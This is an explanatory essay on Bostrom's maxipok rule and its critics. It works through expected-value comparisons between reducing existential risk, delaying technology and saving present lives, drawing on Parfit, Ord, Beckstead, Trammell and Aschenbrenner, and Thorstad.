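# Maxipok and the near-lexical priority of reducing existential risk

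## The maxipok rule and what near-lexical priority means

Maxipok is a rule of thumb in ethics that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome without an existential catastrophe, an event in which humanity goes extinct prematurely or permanently loses most of its potential. The rule is for people acting for the good of humanity as a whole, such as a philanthropist choosing between causes.

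The maxipok rule belongs to a wider debate about how much the distant future should count in present decisions. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive today, so a small improvement in the odds of survival can seem to outweigh very large benefits to the living. Bostrom concluded that existential safety should dominate altruistic priorities. Critics ask whether following the rule would require sacrificing present people for minute reductions in risk. The answer depends a good deal on how strong a priority the rule expresses, and Bostrom's writings allow both a stronger and a weaker interpretation.

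### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, surveyed threats to humanity, among them nuclear war, engineered viruses and a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals. He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A conventional world war is a global danger from which humanity could eventually recover. He put even a ten-year Nazi-style empire in the same group, though he called such events extremely horrible. An existential risk is global and allows no recovery, because it would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page from Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, compares such a loss of potential to a life sentence or severe brain damage in one person's life.

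In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) kept the definition with small changes. He replaced his earlier classes of existential catastrophe (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four new ones, all defined in terms of technological maturity. A civilization reaches technological maturity when it comes close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve.

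Human extinction is on the list if it happens before technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach maturity. Civilization might collapse for good, collapse and recover over and over, or level off far below what it could have achieved, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology. In a flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". By "dismally" Bostrom means that only a small part of the possible value comes about, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly put things right. One of his examples is a rich civilization of machines without consciousness, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity in good shape, but later events destroy its prospects. Bostrom thinks people today can do nothing about that except make sure humanity reaches maturity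 in the best possible condition.

He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species Homo sapiens, so whether the replacement of biological humans would be a catastrophe depends on what replaces them. Calling a future dismally flawed requires a view about what is valuable, whereas an observer could establish that extinction or stagnation had happened without making any moral judgement. Two people who both follow maxipok may therefore disagree about which futures are OK. OK futures also range from splendid ones to mediocre ones that stop short of catastrophe, and the rule does not rank one above the other, which some critics regard as its main defect.

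### Why extinction seems so much worse than other disasters

The case for giving these outcomes priority relies on a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984 and that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the first war or the one between the two wars. He thought most people would choose the first, but he believed the second is very much greater.

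Counting deaths alone gives the opposite result. In a world of eight billion people, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion, and killing everyone adds 80 million. Parfit's judgement rests on the people who would never live. He wrote that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that possible history were one day, everything up to now would fit into a fraction of a second. The 80 million survivors or their descendants could in time rebuild, and humanity could live out the rest of that history. If they never recovered, the war with survivors would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, a case of permanent stagnation, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

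Parfit's verdict depends on an impersonal moral view, on which the lives of people who might exist in the future count as well as the lives of people alive now. Bostrom used a simple version of this view. He assumed that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value depends neither on when it takes place nor on whether the person already exists. On a person-affecting view, by contrast, only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway count, and creating new people brings no moral gain. Someone who holds this view can still think the second war is far worse than the first because it kills 80 million more people, but they would give no weight to the billion years of future lives it prevents.

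Bostrom also looked for support outside the impersonal view. He cited the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. He also suggested that the living may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. These are good reasons to worry about extinction, but they don't make reducing existential risk a near-absolute priority. That conclusion comes from the impersonal view, which counts the very large number of future lives at stake. Bostrom accepted that the priority of reducing existential risk may vary substantially from one moral theory to another.

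### How maxipok differs from maximin

Maxipok's name makes it easy to confuse with maximin, an older principle of choice: "Choose the action that has the best worst-case outcome." Both rules focus on disaster, and Bostrom distinguished them in 2002 and again in 2013.

Bostrom argues that nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. Physicists have considered the possibility of a vacuum phase transition, a change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. One could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could arrive at any moment. Every available action therefore has imminent extinction as its worst case, so a follower of maximin has to choose whichever action would be best if extinction were near. Suppose one policy halves the risk of extinction but requires some austerity, while another leaves the risk unchanged and pays for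 festivities. If everyone is going to die next week regardless, the festivities are better, so maximin favours them even though the other policy might have saved the world. Bostrom finds this implication implausible, if tempting.

Maxipok ranks policies by the likelihood of the catastrophe, so the policy that halves the risk ranks first. In 2002 Bostrom described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning a rule under which anything above some threshold is good enough. That describes only how maxipok treats outcomes, since any OK outcome will do. A person who follows maxipok also maximizes the probability of getting an OK outcome.

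### The limits Bostrom placed on the rule

In both papers, Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion, meaning one that holds unless something else outweighs it. He said it lacks absolute validity because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. This leaves open how much existential safety a person may give up for those other ends.

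Maxipok also applies only when people act out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, a restriction Bostrom made explicit in 2013 by adding the word "impersonal". A mother who buys medicine for her child is not trying to benefit humanity impartially, so maxipok has no bearing on her decision. It would apply to money she had already decided to spend on the good of humanity. Bostrom thought such unrestricted altruism too rare to waste on "feel-good projects". In 2002 he had given a reason to expect such waste. People who work to reduce existential risks get less emotional reward than people who help visible victims, because the goal is somewhat abstract and the risks do not yet cause anyone to suffer.

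The Future of Humanity Institute adds a further limit in its answers, describing the reduction of existential risk as a dominant moral priority when people pursue it "by means of deontologically permissible methods". Deontological theories include duties and prohibitions that do not depend on consequences. A side constraint is a prohibition, such as a ban on killing the innocent, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Someone who accepts side constraints first rules out the forbidden options, then chooses the remaining option with the best chance of an OK outcome. Maxipok as Bostrom worded it does not include that first step.

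On the same page, the institute considers whether people should help those in need now instead of reducing existential risk. It says the easy answer is to do both, and "perhaps the easy answer is the correct answer". It also acknowledges that the underlying disputes in moral philosophy and population ethics have no agreed solution. This position is weaker than the claim that one good always takes priority over the other.

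Bostrom also allowed that an existential catastrophe could, in unusual circumstances, be beneficial, for instance if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the milder catastrophe in such a case, because neither is an OK outcome and choosing the milder one would not make an OK outcome more probable.

### Three ways to read the priority

A rule of thumb can be worth following in most cases even if it goes wrong in some. Using it sensibly requires some idea of when to set it aside, and writing the choice down helps with that.

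Suppose someone can either raise the probability of an OK outcome, one in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe, by an amount d, or give people alive now a benefit b. For simplicity, let every OK outcome be worth V and every existential catastrophe be worth nothing. If providing the benefit would also change the probability of an OK outcome, d is the net difference in that probability between the two options.

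Bostrom treats the probabilities here as degrees of belief, meaning the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. He compares an existential risk to a cave that might contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether the lion is there, even if it turns out to be empty.

Strict lexical priority is the simplest and most extreme reading. The term comes from the way dictionaries order words: the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. One good has lexical priority over another if any gain in the first, however small or unlikely, outweighs any amount of the second. On this reading, a person chooses d over b whenever d is greater than zero, regardless of the size of V or b. Present benefits could only break exact ties, which would hardly ever occur because almost any large-scale action shifts the chance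 of catastrophe at least slightly.

On the expected-value reading, size matters. To find the expected value of an action, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the probability of an OK outcome is p to begin with, then reducing the risk has an expected value of (p + d) × V, and helping present people has an expected value of p × V + b. Taking p × V away from both sides leaves a simple test:

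d × V > b, or equivalently d > b / V.

Reducing the risk is better when this holds and worse when b is larger. The test does not depend on the starting probability, so it is the same whether humanity faces a 1% risk or the 25% that Bostrom in 2002 considered the lowest reasonable estimate, although a bigger risk leaves more room for a large d.

Near-lexical priority is the expected-value reading with an enormous V. Existential safety and present benefits still trade off at a finite rate, but the rate is so steep that present benefits affect the choice only when the options are almost equally safe. If V is 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's figure for a humanity that stays on Earth, and b is a million lives saved now, then b / V is 10⁻¹⁰. Any gain in the probability of an OK outcome greater than one in ten billion is then worth more than the million lives.

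The table compares the readings for that choice. Its last column repeats the calculation with V at only 10¹⁰ lives, slightly more than the number of people alive today. The figures in brackets are d × V, the expected number of future lives.

| Gain in probability (d) | Strict lexical priority | Expected value, V = 10¹⁶ lives | Expected value, V = 10¹⁰ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk (10 trillion) | Reduce the risk (10 million) |
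| 1 in 1 million | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk (10 billion) | Save the million (10,000) |
| 1 in 1 billion | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk (10 million) | Save the million (10) |
| 1 in 100 billion | Reduce the risk | Save the million (100,000) | Save the million (0.1) |

With V at 10¹⁶, expected value and strict lexical priority give the same answer until the gain in probability becomes extraordinarily small, but with the smaller V they differ at much larger gains. The exchange rate is therefore steep because the estimate of V is so large, and someone who doubts that estimate can accept expected-value reasoning and still reject near-lexical priority.

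"Near-lexical" describes how the rule behaves under these assumptions and is not Bostrom's own term. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be a "dominant consideration", which could fit either the near-lexical or the strict reading.

### The gap between the wording and the argument

Taken literally, maxipok is a strict lexical rule, because a person who maximizes the probability of an OK outcome considers only that probability. The rule has no term for cost, and neither b nor V appears in it. If one option raises the probability by one in a trillion and the other saves a million people, the rule requires choosing the first.

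Bostrom instead gives an expected-value argument. He estimates how much value an existential catastrophe would destroy (V), multiplies it by a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe (d), and observes that the product is larger than the benefits people usually seek (b). This argument can only support the test d × V > b. It shows that existential safety takes priority in a huge range of cases, but not in all of them, because for any finite V there is a d small enough to fail the test. Bostrom came close to blurring this difference when he wrote that one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more in expectation than any ordinary good. On his own Earth-only figure, reducing the risk by one in a hundred billion is worth 100,000 lives, which is less than saving a million people.

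Bostrom acknowledged this gap himself in 2013, when he wrote that the problem of making the right decision "simplifies" to following maxipok "given certain assumptions". V has to be very large, the available values of d must not be vanishingly small, and OK outcomes have to be similar enough in value that we can safely ignore the differences between them. If all of this holds, ranking options by the probability of an OK outcome gives nearly the same order as ranking them by expected value, and is much easier. This is a respectable defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't justify following the rule where the assumptions fail.

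*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later critique, attributes to Bostrom the principle that existential risk reduction should be the sole priority of altruists who care equally about all times. It then replaces the rule of thumb with the precise claim that, in decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in the good it does by changing the probability of existential catastrophe. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. Unlike a rule of thumb, which can only be more or less useful, this claim can be true or false. It is stronger than Bostrom's rule because a few important counterexamples would refute it. But it is not lexical, since it measures everything in expected value and allows a small loss of existential safety in exchange for some other gain.

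The expected-value defence has its own difficulty with very small probabilities. If nothing limits how large V can be, it leads to fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, a gamble at that probability is better if the prize is large enough. In the symbols above, for any fixed b and any fixed d above zero, some V makes d × V greater than b. One way to resist this conclusion is to hold that value has an upper bound. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom set aside both infinite values and extremely small chances as unresolved problems.

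Near-lexical priority is a weaker commitment than fanaticism because it involves one particular value of V, which is very large but finite. If V is 10¹⁶ lives, raising the probability of an OK outcome by 10⁻¹⁷ is worth a tenth of a life, so a person who could save one stranger instead should do that.

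## Delaying technology to reduce existential risk by one percentage point

A year after proposing maxipok, Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than 10 million years. The paper compares the value of reaching the distant future sooner with the value of making it more likely that humanity reaches it at all. The lives that faster progress would save today hardly affect this comparison.

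### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom began with the Virgo Supercluster, a vast collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, he estimated, the energy of one star could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If a computer that reproduces the brain's processing also has the brain's experiences, the number of human minds that the supercluster could support at once is

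10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of these minds lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10²⁸ fewer lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gave a smaller estimate, counting only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives, which is still thousands of times Earth's present population. He assumed that these lives would be worth living, since a civilization able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.

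Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" for this loss from delay. The EA Forum wiki entry *Astronomical waste* lists several writers who use the phrase for the loss from extinction instead, which blurs the distinction the argument relies on.

### Why safety comes before speed

On these figures, a policy that brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than saving everyone now alive. Bostrom still argued against developing technology as fast as possible, because a delay removes only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe removes nearly all of it. The delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, and galaxies last for billions of years.

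The exchange rate between delay and risk follows from the expected-value test in the previous section. Let p be the probability of an OK outcome without the delay, and V the value of the future if humanity gets an OK outcome on the original schedule. Waiting T years raises the probability by d. Each year of waiting also loses a fraction r of the future's value, so for delays that cost only a small part of the future, V falls to about (1 − rT) × V. Waiting is better when

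(p + d) × (1 − rT) × V > p × V.

The two sides are equal when T = d / (r × (p + d)). If the probability of an OK outcome is close to 1, T is roughly d / r, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 0.01 / r years.

A civilization that could use its stars at a steady rate for a billion years would lose a billionth of the total by starting one year late. If r is that fraction, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 0.01 / r, or 10 million years. The figure is higher if humanity is in more danger, because delay loses value only if humanity survives. For example, raising the chance of an OK outcome from 75% to 76% is worth a delay of about 13 million years.

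V appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so the choice between avoiding delay and reducing existential risk depends on r. A larger V makes delay and extinction worse by the same factor, and someone who accepts an estimate of 10¹³ lives a second gets the same exchange rate as someone who accepts 10²⁹. The size of V does matter when the alternative is a benefit to people alive now, because existential safety then has steep priority only if V is enormous.

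### How much of the universe a year of delay loses

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) provides a physical check on r. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth, even at the speed of light. Everything that people could still affect lies within a sphere whose radius is about 16.5 billion light years, after factoring out the expansion of space. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the sphere loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion.

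About three of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable every year. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) acknowledged that such losses might seem to call for "a grand strategy of haste", but he argued that the relative loss is what matters. Because that loss is only one part in 5 billion per year, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify up to 50 million years of delay, five times Bostrom's figure. The loss becomes serious only over far longer periods. By Ord's estimates, a delay of a billion years would forfeit about 20% of the reachable galaxies, and after about 150 billion years only the 55 in our Local Group would remain reachable.

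Ord's estimate depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and he warns that a different model would require a new analysis. His estimate also counts only the galaxies that move out of reach, not the energy that stars waste in the meantime. The EA Forum entry reports a cruder estimate by the researcher Paul Christiano that includes both losses. Christiano argues that because the universe has existed for around 10 billion years, it would be surprising if cosmic processes were destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. He infers r from the universe's age rather than measuring it, but his result is in the same range as Ord's.

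The table converts these estimates into delays, and adds three rates at which someone might discount the future.

| Yearly loss (r) | Where it comes from | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | Christiano's rough bound | 100 million years |
| 1 in 5 billion | Ord's estimate of lost galaxies | 50 million years |
| 1 in 1 billion | Bostrom's figure for delay | 10 million years |
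| 0.01% | Discount rate | 100 years |
| 0.1% | Discount rate | 10 years |
| 1% | Discount rate | 1 year |

### How far the assumptions can bend

Bostrom said two of his assumptions, that value adds up across people and that it does not depend on timing, can be relaxed somewhat. The formula gives an idea of how much.

The argument for accepting delay does not depend much on simply adding up the value of lives. Suppose the value of the future grows only with the square root of the number of lives. A catastrophe that prevents all future lives still destroys all of that value, but losing 2% of the lives destroys only about 1% of it. One percentage point of risk is then worth about 20 million years of delay, twice as much as under simple addition. If extra lives stop adding value beyond a certain number, a delay may lose no value. Diminishing value makes V smaller, which strengthens the case for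 present benefits but not the case for developing technology faster.

The argument requires giving some weight to people who do not yet exist, and person-affecting views give different results. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster AI development on the grounds that it benefits people alive today. That dispute belongs with the case of when to launch superintelligence.

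Time discounting weakens the argument far more. A pure discount rate makes a good count for less simply because it comes later. At 1% a year, delaying the whole future by one year cuts its value by about 1%, which is ten million times Bostrom's figure for r. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth only a year of delay. The same rate makes one life today count for as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now, which is why many philosophers reject it. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes a case for faster progress that rests only on such impatience as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Still, Bostrom's conclusion does not require a discount rate of exactly zero. A one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a decade's delay if the discount rate is below about 0.1% a year.

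A third assumption is that the choice between speed and safety has no other lasting effects. Beckstead (2013) objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom had compared reducing existential risk with speeding up development and with ordinary short-term benefits, but not with other ways of changing the long-term future. Social norms, political systems and values can persist because of accidents of history, as the US Constitution has. Beckstead called any lasting shift in the world's course a trajectory change. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example, but his objection concerns smaller changes, such as making every later century slightly better.

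Permanent improvements to the future can easily matter more than developing technology sooner. If each year of delay loses one billionth of the future's value, as Bostrom's figures imply, making the future permanently one millionth better is worth a thousand years of delay. Such improvements can also matter as much as reducing existential risk. If an OK outcome is already very likely, making every OK future 1% better is worth about as much as removing one percentage point of existential risk, yet maxipok counts only the risk reduction. Beckstead found it plausible that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology, but he objected to inferring from this that it matters more than everything else.

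Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply with his essay. Bostrom pointed out that getting permanently stuck in a state radically worse than humanity could have reached already counts as an existential catastrophe, so the rule covers many trajectory changes. He agreed that the concept is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. He wrote that if they vary continuously between those extremes, people would need "a more complicated calculation". This is a concession because the calculation would have to include differences between OK outcomes.

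### When going slower makes things worse

On Bostrom's figures, a delay of 10 million years is worth accepting if it reduces existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom did not claim that a long delay would achieve this reduction, and waiting can itself be dangerous. Suppose that each year before the new technology arrives carries a probability s of an existential catastrophe, and that the technology would end this danger. The expected loss from a year of delay is then r + s instead of r. The EA Forum entry uses an illustrative risk of 0.1% per decade, or about one in 10,000 a year. At that rate, a century of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, so the longest delay worth accepting falls from 10 million years to about 100. Almost all of the expected loss from delay now comes from the risk of catastrophe rather than from lost galaxies, so the priority of safety can itself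 be a reason to hurry.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) used an economic model to argue that speeding up technology in every sector at once typically lowers the chance that a man-made catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the annual risk in the short run. Their first reason was that faster progress means less time at each level of technology, including the dangerous ones. Their second was that it makes society richer, and a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety, so under good policy the annual risk rises at first and later falls. They allowed exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where the acceleration itself creates danger.

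Whether delaying technology reduces existential risk depends largely on which of two kinds of risk is larger. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, such as living with nuclear arsenals, and builds up over time. Transition risk comes from the experiments that lead to new technology. In a passage quoted in the business essay 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that carrying out the same risky experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, as long as the danger per year rises in proportion to the number of experiments that year. If it rises more steeply, speed adds risk. For example, if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly danger, the experiments take half as long but their total danger doubles.

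In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate that minimizes existential risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development increases both consumption and safety. This result comes from models and depends on faster progress bringing protective technologies sooner, richer societies paying for more safety, or both. Still, it shows that a follower of maxipok cannot assume that slower development is safer.

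Forethought is more doubtful about general progress. The effect of advancing science, the economy and everything else by one year depends on what ends humanity. If the end has a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the much higher quality of the final period. If progress causes the end, for instance through the invention of a weapon that inevitably destroys everyone, the end also comes a year earlier and the skipped year is lost. In that case a delay would have no downside to weigh against its benefits. Forethought leaves open which kind of end is more likely, but notes that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, while progress seems to be adding larger man-made risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed therefore depends largely on progress reducing man-made dangers, whether through new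 technology or greater spending on safety.

A permanent halt would not satisfy maxipok, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he also doubted that governments could completely ban a profitable technology. An imperfect ban is good enough for some products, but with self-replicating nanotechnology (tiny machines that could spread through the natural environment), "even a single breach could be terminal".

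Bostrom proposed instead that people try to change the order in which technologies arrive, a policy he named differential technological development. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective equipment while holding back biological weapons and the means of delivering them. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build offensive systems. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other risks and people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

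Sorting technologies this way is harder than the vaccine example suggests. Bostrom also wanted to promote surveillance and intelligence enhancement, but admitted that dictators could use surveillance and that enhancement could make evil people more effective. Forethought argues that if speeding up all progress would be harmful and speeding up some parts would be good, then speeding up the remaining parts is probably even worse than speeding up everything. Those parts might include much of science, technology and economic growth, in which case the progress to accelerate would be moral and institutional.

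## Saving a billion lives now or reducing existential risk very slightly

Unlike the choice between speed and safety, the choice between reducing existential risk and saving people alive now depends on the size of V, the value of the future. Bostrom made this comparison in 2013, using saving a billion lives as his example of an "ordinary" good. His calculation relies on an estimate of how many people could live if no catastrophe happens, and on the assumption that they will live if humanity avoids one.

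### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom's most cautious estimate covers only biological humans on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

Adding the rest of the accessible universe raises the figure to 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives. Bostrom assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. He admitted that these assumptions are debatable, but changing them by a few factors of ten still leaves an astronomical total. For his largest estimate, 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, he assumed that most future minds run on computers and used his earlier figures for the energy of stars and the processing power of brains.

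He then considered reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, so on the Earth-only estimate it is worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or 100 million. That is a lot for such a small change, but it is less than a billion. Someone who accepts only the Earth estimate should save the billion people unless the reduction in risk is at least ten times larger.

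In his second example, Bostrom uses the estimate of 10⁵² lives but assumes only a 1% chance that it is correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ lives in expectation. He then considers reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, and reports that this is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. Multiplying 10⁵⁰ by 10⁻²⁰ actually gives 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more than he reports. His conclusion still stands because the error understates his case.

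| Estimate of the future | Expected lives (V) | Value of a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk | Reduction worth a billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives | 10⁻⁷ |
| Biological humans in the accessible universe | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives | 10⁻²³ |
| Minds on computers, at 1% credence | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴² lives | 10⁻⁴¹ |

Saving a billion people would also change existential risk, for better or worse. Bostrom thought this effect would almost certainly matter more than the direct value of the lives saved. On the last row of the table, a change of one part in 10⁴¹ would be enough, and it is hard to believe that saving a billion people would change the risk by less than that. It is much harder to tell whether the risk would rise or fall, so a strict follower of maxipok would have to decide whether to save them based on a guess.

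### What the future is worth if the danger continues

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the impersonal view and expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument, and disputes the size of V. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Let each century of human existence have the same value v, and let r now stand for the probability that humanity goes extinct in any given century. Extinction ends all value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

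v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Thorstad represents the pessimistic view of existential risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe per century. At that rate, the expected value of the future is equal to only four centuries like this one, compared with almost a thousand at a rate of 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century, v, and then faces the same expected future as before, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The reduction is therefore worth

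f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. The first reduction is larger, but the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Removing all of this century's risk is worth v, the value of a single century.

If r = 20%, v = 10¹⁰ lives and f = one tenth, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. On Thorstad's model, this reduction is worth 10⁹ lives, the same as saving a billion people. Multiplying two percentage points by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives instead gives 2 × 10¹⁴ lives, or 200,000 times more. The difference would be greater if v were 10⁹ lives a century, as Bostrom assumed for Earth.

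The test from the first section, d × V > b, still applies, but V is now v/r, or 50 billion lives, instead of 10¹⁶. With V this low, present lives regularly outweigh small gains in safety, and reducing existential risk no longer has anything like near-lexical priority. Maxipok itself also does badly in this model, because if a constant risk never ended, every option would have zero probability of avoiding catastrophe forever, and the rule would rank saving a billion people no higher than letting them die.

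The model also implies that the same reduction in existential risk is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.001 × v/r, which is a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%. This counts against treating high risk as a reason to give it more attention, as people who think the risk is high usually do. But the model leaves out the possibility that each percentage point is easier to remove when the risk is high.

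Longer-lasting effects help less than one might expect. If an action reduced the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, it would be worth five ninths of a century. Reducing the risk by 90% forever, from 20% to 2%, would be worth 45 centuries. That would be a very good result, but Thorstad doubts that anything people do today could influence risk for so long.

### Three errors in the usual arithmetic

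*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applied similar reasoning to published estimates, starting with Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸. Thorstad argued that Bostrom confused readers about the difference between period risk, the chance of a catastrophe in one century, and cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future. If the period risk is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ.

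The Earth-only estimate covers a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, the chance of surviving them all is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros. To raise that chance to just 10⁻⁸, people would have to cut the risk to about two in a million per century and keep it there throughout. A reduction that sounds tiny would then be a huge achievement, and later generations would have to do nearly all the work.

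Thorstad called Bostrom's claim misleading, though not strictly false. Whether the complaint is fair depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. If they will be very safe anyway, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ raises the chance of a billion-year future by almost the same amount, and Bostrom's multiplication is fine.

Thorstad next objected that estimates for one danger often leave out background risk, meaning all the other dangers. His example was a calculation by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years (10¹⁶ years of life) unless a biological catastrophe prevented it. They then estimated the value of a programme that reduces biological risk by one hundredth of its original level.

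If the biological risk is 1% a century, within the range they considered, then by their method the programme adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹² years of life. But people it saves from a pandemic can still die in a nuclear war or another catastrophe. With a total risk of 20% a century, the programme adds about 2.5 billion years of life even if it lowers biological risk permanently, and 500 million if it lowers the risk only in this century.

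The remaining error is that Bostrom based his estimate on how many people Earth could support rather than on demographers' predictions of how many there will be. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most developed countries and is falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing wipes humanity out. With 25 billion future lives at stake, saving a billion people is worth as much as reducing extinction risk by four percentage points.

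That projection extends a recent trend over many centuries, and Thorstad invites readers to treat it as uncertain. Groups with high birth rates might become most of the population, or technology might make raising children easier. He replies that birth rates are falling in high-fertility groups too, and that washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline so far. These are reasons to doubt a rapid return to growth, but they are less convincing over a million years, and they barely apply to minds on computers. Thorstad points out that digital minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer to their maximum population than humans would.

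### If later centuries are worth much more

In Thorstad's model, every century has the same value. But future centuries might contain more people living longer and better lives, so he also calculated what happens if value grows steadily. With linear growth, the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first; with quadratic growth, a hundred times as much; and with cubic growth, a thousand times. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

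| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth strengthens the case for safety. At 20% risk and quadratic growth, lowering the risk to 18% is worth 45 billion lives, or 45 times the rescue of a billion people. But matching that rescue still takes a reduction of about a twentieth of a percentage point, so the priority of safety is far from near-lexical. The value of reducing risk becomes very large only when risk is low.

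A commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, however, suggested that value would probably rise very fast as humanity spread into space and then level off near a physical limit, rather than grow steadily. Based on the share of the Sun's energy that people use, the commenter thought a later century could be worth more than a billion times as much as this one. Thorstad replied that he had not considered that pattern of growth.

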